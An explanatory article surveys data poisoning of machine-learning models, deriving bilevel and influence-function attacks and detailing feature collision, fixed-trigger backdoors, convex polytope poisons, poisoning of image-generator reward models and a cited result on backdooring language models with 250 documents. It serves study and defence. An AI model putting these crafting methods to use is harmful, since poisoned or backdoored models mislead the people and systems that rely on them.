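# Heuristic data poisoning attacks: feature collision, fixed patch triggers and related methods

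## What does a data poisoning attack have to compute, and why is the exact computation expensive?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds examples to a machine-learning model's training set, or alters existing ones, so that a model trained on it misbehaves in a way the attacker planned. These examples are called poisons. The idea predates deep learning. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2008 attack on a spam filter in which the attacker puts many words from ordinary mail into spam. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to classify legitimate messages as junk. The paper also cites an industry survey in which organisations feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

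An attacker who can alter one per cent of a dataset has an enormous number of ways to do it, most of them useless. The attacker can see the effect of any one of them only by training a model on the altered data, so finding the best poisons means simulating the victim's training over and over. A heuristic attack replaces that simulation with a rule or objective that takes less computation but requires assumptions about the victim.

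### The model and how the victim trains it

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes, such as photographs of traffic signs into "stop" and "speed limit". A neural-network classifier is a long series of arithmetic operations that use adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, the victim runs labelled examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise it fastest. In gradient descent, the training program moves the parameters in the opposite direction and repeats the process, often many thousands of times.

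A neural network classifier can be split into a feature extractor and a head. The feature extractor, written φ, is the stack of layers that turns an input into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Similar inputs tend to have feature vectors that lie close together. The head is the final layer, usually linear, which divides the feature space into classes with flat boundaries. In a deep network, the extractor usually holds most of the parameters. The head is small, and training it with the features fixed is normally a convex problem, meaning that any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum.

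*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey that sorts around 45 attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes three settings in which a victim can be harmed. Two of these are training from scratch, where the victim collects outside data and trains every layer from random starting weights, and fine-tuning, where the victim downloads a network trained by someone else and adapts it with a smaller dataset. The survey's definition of fine-tuning covers only the case where the victim keeps the feature extractor fixed and trains just the head, which is better described as frozen-extractor fine-tuning. Many practitioners instead do full fine-tuning, which updates all the layers. The two need separate names because an attack can work in one case and fail in the other.

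In the remaining setting, outsourced training, the victim lacks the computing power to train a model and has a third party, the attacker, do it. The victim can only test the finished model, typically by measuring its accuracy on held-out examples.

### What the attacker wants

An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy on test inputs in general, for example by making a sign classifier misread more signs. A targeted attack leaves general accuracy alone and changes the prediction on chosen inputs. It might make the classifier label one particular photograph of a stop sign, the target input, as a speed limit. Speed limit is then the base class, which is the class the attacker wants the target assigned to and the class the poisons come from. A backdoor attack teaches the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a yellow sticker. The classifier then labels any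 stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit and labels all other signs correctly. A backdoor attacker has to modify the test input as well as the training data.

Some attack goals make sense only in some training settings. An ordinary indiscriminate attack is pointless in outsourced training, because the victim would measure the poor accuracy and refuse the model. Cinà and colleagues point to an exception, "sponge" poisoning, which makes the model slower to answer without making it less accurate. Backdoors suit outsourced training well, since a victim who does not know the trigger has no reason to test for it.

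The attack also depends on how much the attacker knows. With full knowledge of the victim's data and model, the attacker can tune the poisons directly against that model. Otherwise, the attacker trains a surrogate model on similar data, crafts the poisons against it, and hopes they transfer to the victim's model. The poisons may also need to survive inspection. Clean-label poisons carry labels that look correct to a human, so the attacker can only make small changes to the pixels. The attack is much easier if the attacker can also assign wrong labels.

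The survey criticizes the literature for testing several targeted attacks on the same image used to tune their poisons. The resulting success rates are fair if the attacker will upload that exact file, but they are weak evidence that the attack would work on a real stop sign, which a car's camera will photograph from a different angle in different light.

### Two nested problems

Put formally, the attacker faces a bilevel optimisation, one optimisation problem wrapped around another. Take the simplest case, a single poison x whose label the attacker has already fixed. Let w stand for the model's parameters, J(w, x) for the victim's training loss on the clean data plus the poison, and V(w) for the loss on a separate set of clean validation examples. An indiscriminate attacker wants to

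choose x to maximise V(ŵ(x)), where ŵ(x) is the w that minimises J(w, x).

The victim solves the inner problem through ordinary training, unaware of the attack. The attacker tries to solve the outer problem, but can influence w only by changing x and letting training run.

Other goals change only the outer objective. Cinà and colleagues cover all of them with one objective, a weighted combination of the loss on clean validation data and the loss on the attacker's chosen inputs. For a targeted attack with a chosen wrong answer, the attacker minimizes both losses, measuring the second against the wrong labels. A backdoor attack uses the same objective, with the trigger pasted onto the chosen inputs.

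Finding the poison by trial and error would take too much retraining. A handwritten digit in MNIST, the standard small test set, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. To learn which way to move each pixel, the attacker would have to change one pixel slightly, retrain the model, measure V, and repeat this for all 784 pixels, just to take one step on one poison. The attacker instead needs a formula for how the trained model changes with the poison.

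### The gradient through training

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, derived such a formula for the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. The same argument works for any model whose training ends at a proper minimum, and it takes only a few lines. By the chain rule,

dV/dx = (dŵ/dx)ᵀ ∇V,

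where ∇V is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the parameters. That part is easy. The hard part is dŵ/dx, the shift in the trained parameters when the poison moves. But at the end of training the parameters sit at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero:

∂J/∂w = 0 at w = ŵ(x).

This has to stay true as x changes, so its derivative with respect to x is zero as well:

∂²J/∂w∂x + H · dŵ/dx = 0.

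H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the training loss with respect to pairs of parameters. It records how sharply the valley curves in every direction. Solving for dŵ/dx and substituting gives

dV/dx = −(∂²J/∂w∂x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇V.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇V gives the direction of parameter change that would harm the model most. The inverse Hessian accounts for how easily the minimum moves in each direction. A small push moves it far where the loss has low curvature and very little where the curvature is high. The mixed derivative on the left relates these parameter changes to the poison image by measuring how much each pixel affects the loss gradient for each parameter.

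Biggio and colleagues start the attack from a copy of a training example with its label flipped. They retrain the model, compute the gradient, move the poison a small fixed distance along it, and repeat until the validation loss stops rising. The steps must be small because a support vector machine's solution depends only on some of its training points, the support vectors, and the gradient is valid only while no point changes its role in that solution.

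That dependence on few points also made the exact method practical in 2012. The matrix to invert has roughly one row for each support vector on the margin, and the experiments used 100 training images, so it could never be much larger than 100 by 100. In the reported runs, on pairs of digits such as 7 against 1, a single poison raised the classification error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. Flipping a label at random raised it much less. This is a striking result for one image, but that image made up about one per cent of the training data, the attacker knew the whole training set, and the results varied a good deal from run to run.

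### What it costs

For a neural network, H has a row and a column for every parameter. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, state that computing and inverting H takes time that grows with the cube of the number of parameters and memory that grows with the square.

A model with a million parameters, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with 10¹² entries. At 4 bytes each, they take up 4 terabytes. Inverting the matrix takes about 10¹⁸ operations, or a few hours on a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, ignoring the memory problem. This gives the attacker one gradient, and they need another each time they adjust the poison slightly and retrain the model. With a billion parameters, the Hessian takes up 4 million terabytes and inverting it takes about 10²⁷ operations, or about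 300,000 years on the same processor.

Even with unlimited memory, an attacker would be evaluating a formula whose assumptions do not quite hold for deep networks. The derivation assumed that training stops where the slope is zero, but people stop training a deep network when the results are good enough, which is usually at some other point. The loss also has many valleys, and H may have no inverse where the loss is flat in some directions.

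The attacker can avoid some of this computation. The attack needs only the product v = H⁻¹∇V, not H⁻¹ itself, and the attacker can find v by solving the linear system Hv = ∇V with the conjugate gradient method. This iterative method never needs the whole matrix. It uses only products of H with a vector z, and each product can be computed from the difference between two ordinary gradients, one taken at w and one a tiny step away along z. The attacker therefore no longer needs the 4 terabytes, and the cubic and quadratic figures apply only to the direct method. But the attack still requires a fully converged model at every step, which is the main difficulty with deep networks. Five years later, Cinà and colleagues took these shortcuts into account and still judged the approach too demanding for models with millions of parameters.

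### Running the training backwards

Back-gradient optimisation, the method that Muñoz-González and colleagues brought to poisoning, gives up on the converged minimum. It treats training as what it physically is, a finite series of updates:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · ∂J/∂w, evaluated at wₜ,

with η the step size. Every update depends smoothly on the poison, so the final parameters do too, and the chain rule applies to the whole series. The attacker begins with ∇V at the end of training and walks back to the start, adding up at each step how much the poison contributed. No inverse Hessian appears anywhere. The time grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the attacker may cut training short: between 60 and 200 steps gave usable gradients for the small models in the experiments.

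Computing the gradient backwards through training requires the parameters from every step. Storing them takes 40 gigabytes for a million parameters and 10,000 steps, and the intermediate results of each step take up far more. Back-gradient optimisation avoids storing the parameters by undoing the updates one at a time, adding back what each one subtracted.

Researchers disagree about whether this recovers the true path. Muñoz-González and colleagues hold that gradient descent with a fixed step size can be traced back exactly. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues write in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that plain gradient descent is not reversible, and they seem to be right about the algorithm as published. Each forward step uses the gradient at the old parameters. Those parameters are unknown when the step is reversed, so the algorithm uses the gradient at the new ones,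 which is close when steps are small but not the same. Adding momentum, a running average of past gradients, makes exact reversal possible in principle, though rounding errors then build up.

The attacker must also know the victim's training procedure or have a good stand-in for it, and the updates must be smooth. The published version improves one poison at a time while holding the others fixed.

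On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, poisons making up 15 per cent of the data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30 per cent, and that of a network with ten hidden neurons to 25 per cent. Ten poisons among about 1,000 images of digits barely changed the error of a convolutional network, the usual design for images, with more than 450,000 parameters, but raised that of logistic regression, a linear classifier, from 2 to 4.3 per cent. Muñoz-González and colleagues cautiously suggested that deep networks may be more resistant to poisoning, but said that they had not tested this properly.

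A later result suggests that earlier attacks were weak at least partly because they were poorly optimised. Engstrom and colleagues compute exact gradients through a full training run with an algorithm called REPLAY. It saves a few checkpoints, then works backwards through the run, recomputing any missing state by retraining from the nearest earlier checkpoint. If the run is split recursively into tenths, 10,000 training steps require roughly 40 stored states and the equivalent of five training runs per gradient. They note that naive automatic differentiation would take terabytes of memory even for MNIST. They let the attacker replace 1,000 of 40,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack lowered test accuracy from 92 to 78 per cent, while the strongest earlier attack, under the same limits, lowered it by less than one point.

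On a standard training routine, the exact gradients were often infinite and did not help find better poisons, so Engstrom and colleagues first altered the network to make its training respond more smoothly to changes in the data. An attacker usually cannot alter a victim's network this way, but the same poisons still cut accuracy from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent in an unmodified training run, a smaller but serious drop. Each gradient also takes as much computation as several training runs. That is practical when training means twelve passes over 40,000 thumbnails, but when one run costs millions of dollars, nobody will pay for several just to move some poisons one step. The exact attack is therefore now feasible for small deep networks but not for large ones.

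### What the heuristics leave out

Goldblum and colleagues regard every other poisoning method as a heuristic approach to the bilevel problem, which is the most useful way to see them. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses "heuristic-based" more narrowly, only for attacks that follow a predefined rule with no optimisation, and puts feature collision in a family of its own. In the wider sense, a heuristic may optimise something, as long as it does not optimise through the victim's training.

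Feature collision drops the inner problem by assuming that most of the victim's training has already happened. If the victim freezes the extractor, then φ is a known, fixed function, and the attacker can alter a base-class image until its features nearly match those of the target input. When the head trains on that image, it learns to assign that part of feature space to the base class, so it classifies the target as the base class too. Making each poison takes some gradient steps through an existing network and no training run. If the victim updates φ, the features of the two images can drift apart again. MetaPoison and gradient matching are designed for victims who train every layer, so they keep an approximation of the inner problem, which requires more computation.

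An attacker who uses a fixed trigger does not have to compute the poison. In BadNets, which established the method, the attacker stamps a patch on some training images and relabels them. Nearly any sufficiently flexible model will learn the patch, so the attacker does not need to find a particular model's weakness. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, note that this takes virtually no knowledge of the victim's model and suits attackers short of time or computing power. Backdoors also work on models so large that computing a Hessian would be impractical. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents compromised language models to a similar degree whether they had 600 million parameters or 13 billion, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean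 text.

Density methods choose poisons using only the data. The attacker estimates where the examples of one class are concentrated and puts poisons there under another class's label, as BetaPoisoning does against linear classifiers. The attacker expects that a model limited to a straight boundary can't separate the poisons from the real examples around them. Label flipping is cruder, since the attacker only mislabels some examples and leaves their inputs unchanged. Choosing the best labels to flip is also intractable, so attackers use heuristics for that.

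The bilevel problem is hard partly because the attacker can influence the parameters only through a small number of poisons. An attacker who controls the training process does not have this limit. They can poison as much of the data as they like, change the loss that training minimises, or edit the weights directly, as long as the model passes the victim's test.

The table lists each shortcut with its goal, the setting where it works most naturally, and the assumption it depends on most.

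| Heuristic | Goal | Setting | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Targeted | Frozen-extractor fine-tuning | The extractor stays fixed, and the attacker has it or a close substitute |
| Fixed trigger | Backdoor | Outsourced training at first, later also training from scratch and fine-tuning | The model can learn the trigger alongside its real task, and the attacker can put the trigger into test inputs |
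| Density-based placement | Indiscriminate | Training a linear model from scratch | The data alone show where a poison does harm, because the model is too simple to isolate it |
| Label flipping | Indiscriminate | Training from scratch | The attacker can mislabel enough examples and nobody corrects them |
| Control of training | Mostly backdoor | Outsourced training | The victim checks little beyond accuracy on clean data |

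## How does feature collision make a fine-tuned model misclassify one chosen input?

An attacker who could write the labels in a victim's training set could make the model classify one particular photograph of a fish as a dog by adding that photograph to the training data with the label "dog". A network with enough parameters would memorise it. But labels often come from human reviewers, who would label the photograph "fish".

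Feature collision gets the same result with a correct label. The attacker alters a picture of a dog until its features nearly match those of the fish, and the reviewer correctly labels it "dog". Shafahi, Huang and colleagues introduced the method in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). They assumed an attacker who has no access to the victim's data collection and leaves images on the web for a scraper to pick up. The method is suited to attacking victims who freeze the feature extractor and train only a new head.

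### The objective and the two steps that minimise it

The attacker picks a target image t and a base image b, which is an ordinary picture from the base class, and looks for the image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The double bars denote straight-line distance, whose square is the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. The first term measures how far x is from the target in feature space. If it is zero, the head gives both images the same output. The second term measures how far x is from the base image, pixel by pixel, and keeps the dog looking like a dog. The constant β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. If β is too high, the poison keeps ordinary dog features and has no effect. If it is too low, the features match the target's, but the picture is so distorted that no reviewer would call it a dog.

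The victim's training appears nowhere in this objective. Two images and a copy of φ are enough.

Starting from x = b, the attacker alternates between two steps. The forward step is ordinary gradient descent on the first term, with step size λ:

x̂ = x − λ∇‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖².

The gradient comes from the same backward pass that people use to train networks, except that the attacker changes the pixels and leaves the parameters alone. The backward step, also called a proximal step, pulls the result back towards the base image:

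x = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ).

This is a weighted average of x̂ and the base image b. With λβ = 0.25, the new image is 80 per cent x̂ and 20 per cent b, so a pixel that had brightness 100 in the base image and moved to 110 in the forward step moves back to 108. The formula comes from minimising ‖x − x̂‖² + λβ‖x − b‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives (x − x̂) + λβ(x − b) = 0, which can be solved for x. A textbook derivation has 2β where the published step has β, but this makes no practical difference because the attacker tunes β by hand. Handling the pixel and feature terms separately is convenient because the pixel term has an exact solution, while the feature term depends on the whole network and needs a gradient.

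A penalty discourages large changes but doesn't forbid them. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated the penalty version against a small network, and one of the resulting poisons was an unrecognisable image of a cat, although those poisons also carried a faint overlay of the target. Another method drops the penalty and, after every gradient step, clips each pixel to within a fixed distance ε of its value in the base image. Shafahi and colleagues also tried this, and later tests mostly use it because it puts a hard limit on the change.

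Either way, the attack takes little compute. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each feature collision attack on ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, took about 40 seconds on one graphics card.

### Why a small change to the pixels can move the features so far

Such an image can exist, even though a feature extractor is supposed to put similar pictures close together, partly because images contain so many numbers. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000. Suppose a single unit in the network adds them all up with weights of +1 or −1, and every number changes by 2 brightness levels out of 255. Random changes mostly cancel, so the sum typically moves by about 2 × √270,000, or roughly 1,000. An attacker who matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight moves the sum by 540,000, about 520 times as far, with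 changes that are equally hard to see.

A real extractor is a long series of such sums with nonlinear functions in between, so the best sign for each pixel's change can shift as the image changes. The attacker therefore recomputes the gradient at each step to get the right direction for every pixel at the current image. Natural photographs rarely differ from one another in such a coordinated way, so ordinary training does little to make the extractor stable against these changes.

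Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, measured the effect in InceptionV3, a widely used image network, with a different attack. In pixel space, the attack moved training images by less than 1 per cent of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but in feature space it moved them by about the full average distance.

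The same weakness produces adversarial examples, which are test images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. A finished poison is also an adversarial example, because a clean model would classify the dog as a fish. When the victim trains on it with the label "dog", the training corrects this mistake but also makes the model classify the real fish as a dog.

### What the poison does to the head

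A toy case with three features shows how this happens. Dogs, the base class, have the label +1, and fish have the label −1. The head computes a weighted sum of the features, and a positive sum means "dog". The clean training set has one dog with features (1, 0, 0) and one fish with (0, 1, 0). The target is another fish, with features (0, 1, 1). Its third feature might be an unusual background that neither training image has.

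Many heads fit the two clean examples exactly, because the third weight multiplies zero in both and can take any value. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, leaves that weight at zero and ends at the solution with the smallest norm, (1, −1, 0). This head gives the target a score of −1, so it classifies the fish correctly.

Now the attacker adds a dog picture whose features sit at (0, 1, 0.9), nearly on top of the target. The clean head would give it −1, but its label is +1. The two clean examples still fix the first two weights at 1 and −1, so the third weight has to satisfy

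−1 + 0.9w₃ = 1,

which gives w₃ = 2.22. The target's score becomes −1 + 2.22 = +1.22, and the model now calls the fish a dog. Both clean examples keep exactly the scores they had before, since their third feature is zero. A victim who checks accuracy on ordinary images would notice nothing, even though the weight vector has turned by 58 degrees.

The attack worked because the clean data left the third weight free. Suppose the training set also contains two more fish, at (0, 1, 0.8) and (0, 1, 1.2). There are then five examples and three weights, and no head can fit them all. The least-squares solution is about (1, −0.82, 0.44). It gives the target −0.38 and the poison −0.42, so the model classifies both as fish and the attack fails. A single poison is therefore most dangerous when the target has a feature that is nearly absent from the clean training data. Koh and Liang saw this in a real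 network, where their attack pushed the altered image in a direction in which the other training images varied little.

### One poison among 1,801 examples

Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on InceptionV3, pre-trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. They froze every layer except the last and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each class and one poison image. They removed test images that also appeared in the training set, which left 698 dogs and 401 fish. They then attacked each of these 1,099 images separately, using a new poison image and training a new last layer each time.

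All 1,099 attacks succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6 per cent, so most targets were well past the decision boundary. Accuracy on the test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5 per cent, and by 0.4 points at worst. On this test set, 0.2 points is about two photographs, including the target itself.

The poison rotated the head's weight vector by 23 degrees on average. Most of the rotation happened during the first pass through the training data, which suggests that the attacker doesn't need to know how long the victim will train. Accuracy barely fell despite this rotation, as we would expect from the toy case if most of the rotation was in directions that few ordinary images use. The attack also succeeded every time with each pixel's change limited to 2 levels out of 255.

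### The influence-function attack on the same task

Koh and Liang had attacked the same network on the same dog-versus-fish task a year earlier, by a route much closer to the exact computation. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example changed slightly, without retraining the model. For a change to the pixels of a training image x, the effect on the target's loss is, up to a constant factor,

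−∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∂²J/∂w∂x,

where ∇L(t) is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the parameters. This is the gradient through training that Biggio and colleagues derived for support vector machines, with the loss on one target in place of the loss on a validation set. It is affordable here because the extractor is frozen and H covers only the weights of the head. For 2,048 weights, H has about 4 million entries.

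The attacker moves every pixel of one training image a small step in the direction that raises the target's loss, retrains the head and recomputes the formula, then repeats these steps 100 times. By altering one training image per target, Koh and Liang changed the model's prediction on 335 (57 per cent) of the 591 test images that the clean model had classified correctly. Altering two images per target raised this to 77 per cent, and altering ten changed the prediction on all but one test image.

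Shafahi and colleagues compare their 100 per cent with this 57 per cent, but the comparison favours feature collision. Koh and Liang allowed only changes so small that they vanish when each pixel is rounded to one of the usual 256 levels, while even the strict version of feature collision could change every pixel by two levels. The influence attack would presumably have done better if allowed changes that large. The tighter limit is also rather impractical for an attacker, since saving the poison as an ordinary 8-bit image file would erase the changes. Koh and Liang also modified an image that was already in the training set, whereas Shafahi and colleagues added a new one.

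Feature collision's clearer advantage is that the attacker needs less knowledge and computation. The influence attack needs the victim's training data, because H depends on them, and it retrains the head after every step. Feature collision requires neither the data nor the retraining, but it doesn't directly check whether the attack works. The attacker brings the poison close to the target in feature space and relies on the head, once trained on the poison, to misclassify the target.

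### Why one poison is usually not enough

Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100 per cent success is not generally possible, and explain why their attack achieved it. InceptionV3 produces 2,048 features, so a head that separates two classes has 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples. This gives a system with more unknowns than equations, which has a solution for any labels, including the poison's, unless the features of some examples are exact combinations of the features of others. The head can therefore fit the poison along with the other examples, as it could in the toy case before the extra fish were added.

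Fitting the poison changes how the model classifies the target only because the two are close in feature space. Shafahi and colleagues stopped crafting a poison when it was less than 3 units from the target in that space, or after 1,000 steps. They chose 3 because no two images in the training set were closer together than that.

They extended the argument to several classes by comparing the number of examples with the number of features times the number of classes. When they added 900 cats to the dogs and fish, the attack still succeeded on all 100 targets. But this comparison overstates the attack's reliability, because with more classes, each example's labelled class must also outscore more alternatives. Later tests met the same condition but had very different results.

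In their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 that had learned its features on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained a new head on 2,500 images from CIFAR-10. The head mapped 512 features to ten classes, so it had 5,120 weights, about twice the number of training images. The attacker knew the extractor, could place 25 poisons and could change each pixel by up to 8 levels. Feature collision succeeded in 22 per cent of 100 trials with randomly chosen targets and base classes. On TinyImageNet, a set of somewhat larger images, it succeeded in 49 per cent of trials with 250 poisons and a different network.

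The problem was probably that many of the poisons never got close enough to the target. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels square and contains 3,072 numbers, so in the calculation above the advantage of coordinated changes over random ones falls from a factor of about 520 to about 55. Similarly, Shafahi and colleagues had found on ImageNet that they needed fewer steps to craft a poison when the base image had a higher resolution. The head seems to have had enough capacity, because when Schwarzschild and colleagues trained such a head on clean data, it fitted 99.98 per cent of its 2,500 training images.

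A recent test in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. It followed the benchmark's protocol on a pre-trained ResNet-18, with 500 poisons among 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Feature collision succeeded in 15 per cent of trials when pixels could change by up to 8 levels, 25 per cent at 16 levels and 35 per cent at 22. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so 15 per cent means three successes, but the success rate rose as the pixel limit was loosened. Under the same limits, a polytope attack, which surrounds the target with poisons instead of pushing each one onto it, succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent of trials against the same model.

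Using more poisons compensates for weak ones, as long as poisons also make up a larger share of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the benchmark's training set at 2,500 images, increased the number of poisons, and measured the following success rates.

| Poisons among 2,500 images | Share of the data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1% | 22% |
| 50 | 2% | 23% |
| 100 | 4% | 59% |
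| 250 | 10% | 93% |

When the share was instead held at 1 per cent and the dataset grew from 1,000 to 50,000 images, the success rate moved between 10 and 23 per cent with no clear trend. Five hundred poisons in 50,000 images did no better than 25 in 2,500. As in the toy case, the clean images outvoted the poisons, but on a larger scale. Ten per cent is a large share of someone else's dataset to control, and far more than the single image that made the method famous.

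Success also depends heavily on the target. Xu and colleagues trained clean heads on a frozen ResNet-18 in 100 runs and recorded the average confidence in each test image's correct class over the whole of training. Feature collision succeeded much less often on the images with the highest average confidence than on those with the lowest. They included only targets that the clean model classified correctly at the end of every run, so the difference does not come from images the model already got wrong. The average success rate therefore underestimates the chances of an attacker who can pick an easy target from a hundred, and overestimates the chances of one who needs a specific, typical-looking target to be misclassified.

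### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs the extractor, the target image and a way to get the poison into the training data. The extractor is often the easiest to get. Goldblum and colleagues point out that most people who fine-tune a network start from one of a few standard public models, which anyone can download. If the attacker guesses the wrong model, the poison collides with the target in the wrong feature space. A victim who also trains the extractor is harder to attack. Shafahi and colleagues needed dozens of poisons and further tricks in that case.

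The need for the target image is harder to meet, because the objective contains φ(t), the features of one particular file. In the toy case, the poisoned head gives a fish with features (0, 1, c) a score of −1 + 2.22c, which is positive only if c is above 0.45. If a second photograph of the same fish has less of the unusual background, say c = 0.4, the model classifies it correctly.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this by crafting poisons for one image and then showing the model its mirror image. The attack's success rate fell from 92 per cent to 7 per cent. The exact figures don't carry over to frozen extractors, because training updated all the victim model's layers and the attacker used 50 poisons with a faint overlay of the target. The network had also trained without mirrored images, so flipping the target probably moved its features further than it would in a network trained with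 them, as is usual. Still, photographing the target from a new angle at dusk would change the image more than mirroring it does.

An attacker with several photographs of the target can make the attack more effective. Koh and Liang altered a single training image to raise the average loss over 30 photographs of the same dog in different poses and places. This changed the model's predictions for 16 of them, but the attacker had used all 30 to craft the poison. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports a stricter test, which used cars photographed at every few degrees of rotation and measured success on angles the attacker had not used. Against victims that trained only the head, targeting the average feature vector of five photographs of a car instead of the features of one raised success on those angles by more than 16 per cent, without additional poisons. The feature collision objective can also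 use this average in place of φ(t).

An attacker who can submit the exact file, for instance to an upload filter, does not face this difficulty. Shafahi and colleagues also suggest attacking face recognition at a staffed security desk, where the attacker can't alter the input. That example fits their method badly, because the attacker also can't know in advance exactly which picture the camera will take.

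Some newer attacks avoid the problem by targeting a concept instead of an image. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses feature collision against reward models, which developers use to fine-tune image generators. These models score pictures by how much people are likely to prefer them. Many consist of a small trainable head on top of a frozen public encoder such as CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Feature collision works best against models built this way.

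To make a generator favour strawberries whenever someone asks for fruit, the attacker takes a good picture of fruit without strawberries and shifts its CLIP features towards those of a strawberry picture. The attacker then submits the altered picture to human annotators alongside a worse picture of fruit. The annotators should prefer the better picture, and their honest choice trains the head to give strawberry features a high score. The attacker uses many strawberry pictures as collision targets, so the attack does not depend on any one of them appearing later.

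Duan and colleagues found that letting pixels move by more than about 8 levels brought the poisons little closer to the target's features. They tested six attack goals, with poisons making up 2 per cent of the preference data. The clean CLIP-based reward model preferred the picture with the attacker's concept in 26 to 56 per cent of test pairs, depending on the goal, while the poisoned model preferred it in 90 to 100 per cent.

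## Does feature collision work when the attacker does not know the victim's feature extractor?

A poison that collides with the target in one network usually fails to collide with it in another. *Bullseye Polytope* reports a test of this on poisons that Schwarzschild and colleagues had published with their benchmark. The feature collision poisons, which had succeeded in 22 per cent of trials against the attacker's own ResNet-18, succeeded in only 6 per cent against a second ResNet-18 with different weights and in 4 to 7 per cent against four other architectures.

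The attacker fits the pixel changes to the weights of one network. In a second network whose weights had unrelated signs, the effects of those changes would mostly cancel, and they would do no better than random changes. Networks trained on similar photographs are related, so some of the effect carries over, but often too little for the attack to work. If the second network computed the same features in a different order, the distances between images in feature space would stay the same and the collision would survive.

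### Colliding in many networks at once

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, studied an attacker who cannot see or query the victim's model. The attacker trains several surrogates and looks for poisons that work on all of them, hoping that they will also work on a network outside the set. The direct way to do this is to minimise the feature collision distance summed over surrogates i and poisons j:

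Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖φᵢ(xⱼ) − φᵢ(t)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖².

The division matters because networks produce features of very different sizes. Suppose the target's feature vector has length 100 in one surrogate and length 1 in another. Without the division, a 10 per cent error would add 100 to the sum of squared errors in the first and only 0.01 in the second, so the optimiser would do little to reduce the error in the second. With the division, each adds 0.01.

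Feature collision with many surrogates at once heavily constrains each poison. Eighteen surrogates with 512 features each would impose 9,216 conditions on a CIFAR-10 image that contains 3,072 numbers. Zhu and colleagues found that the optimiser then tends to add visible traces of the target to the poison. In one of their examples, the tail of the target fish is visible in a picture of a hook, which a human reviewer might notice.

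### Surrounding the target

Their alternative, the Convex Polytope attack, lets the poisons stay further away as long as they surround the target. A convex combination of several points is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. All such averages together fill a convex polytope, which is a line segment for two points and a triangle for three. The attacker minimises

½ Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ φᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²

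over both the poisons xⱼ and the weights cᵢⱼ, while keeping every pixel within ε of its value in the base image. The weights can differ from one surrogate to the next, so the target may sit in a different part of the polytope in each.

The reason for this objective is a short piece of algebra. Let s(z) = w·z + b be the amount by which the head scores the base class above some other class for an image with features z. If φ(t) = Σⱼ cⱼφ(xⱼ), then

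s(φ(t)) = w·Σⱼ cⱼφ(xⱼ) + b = Σⱼ cⱼ s(φ(xⱼ)) > 0,

because the weights add up to one and every poison has a positive s. The same holds for each of the other classes, so a head that puts all the poisons in the base class must put the target there too. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse. If the target lies outside the polytope, a flat boundary can pass between them, so some linear head classifies all the poisons as the base class and the target as something else.

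Adding a fourth feature to the earlier toy case of dogs and fish shows how a second poison helps. The feature is zero in the two clean examples and in the target, which now sits at (0, 1, 1, 0). Fitting one dog poison at (0, 1, 1, 1) requires w₃ + w₄ = 2. Gradient descent from zero splits this evenly, so w₃ = w₄ = 1 and the target's score is −1 + 1 = 0, on the boundary. Fitting a second dog poison at (0, 1, 1, −1) also requires w₃ − w₄ = 2, so w₃ = 2 and w₄ = 0. The target's score rises to +1, although each poison is ten times as far from the target as the single poison in the original example.

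The guarantee depends on two conditions that an attacker cannot check in an unknown network. One is that the head puts every poison in the base class. In a test with five poisons in *Bullseye Polytope*, the victims' heads did so for only 84 per cent of poisons. Attacks that failed did so mainly because clean images from the target's own class lay close to the target in the victim's feature space, much as the extra fish defeated the attack in the toy case.

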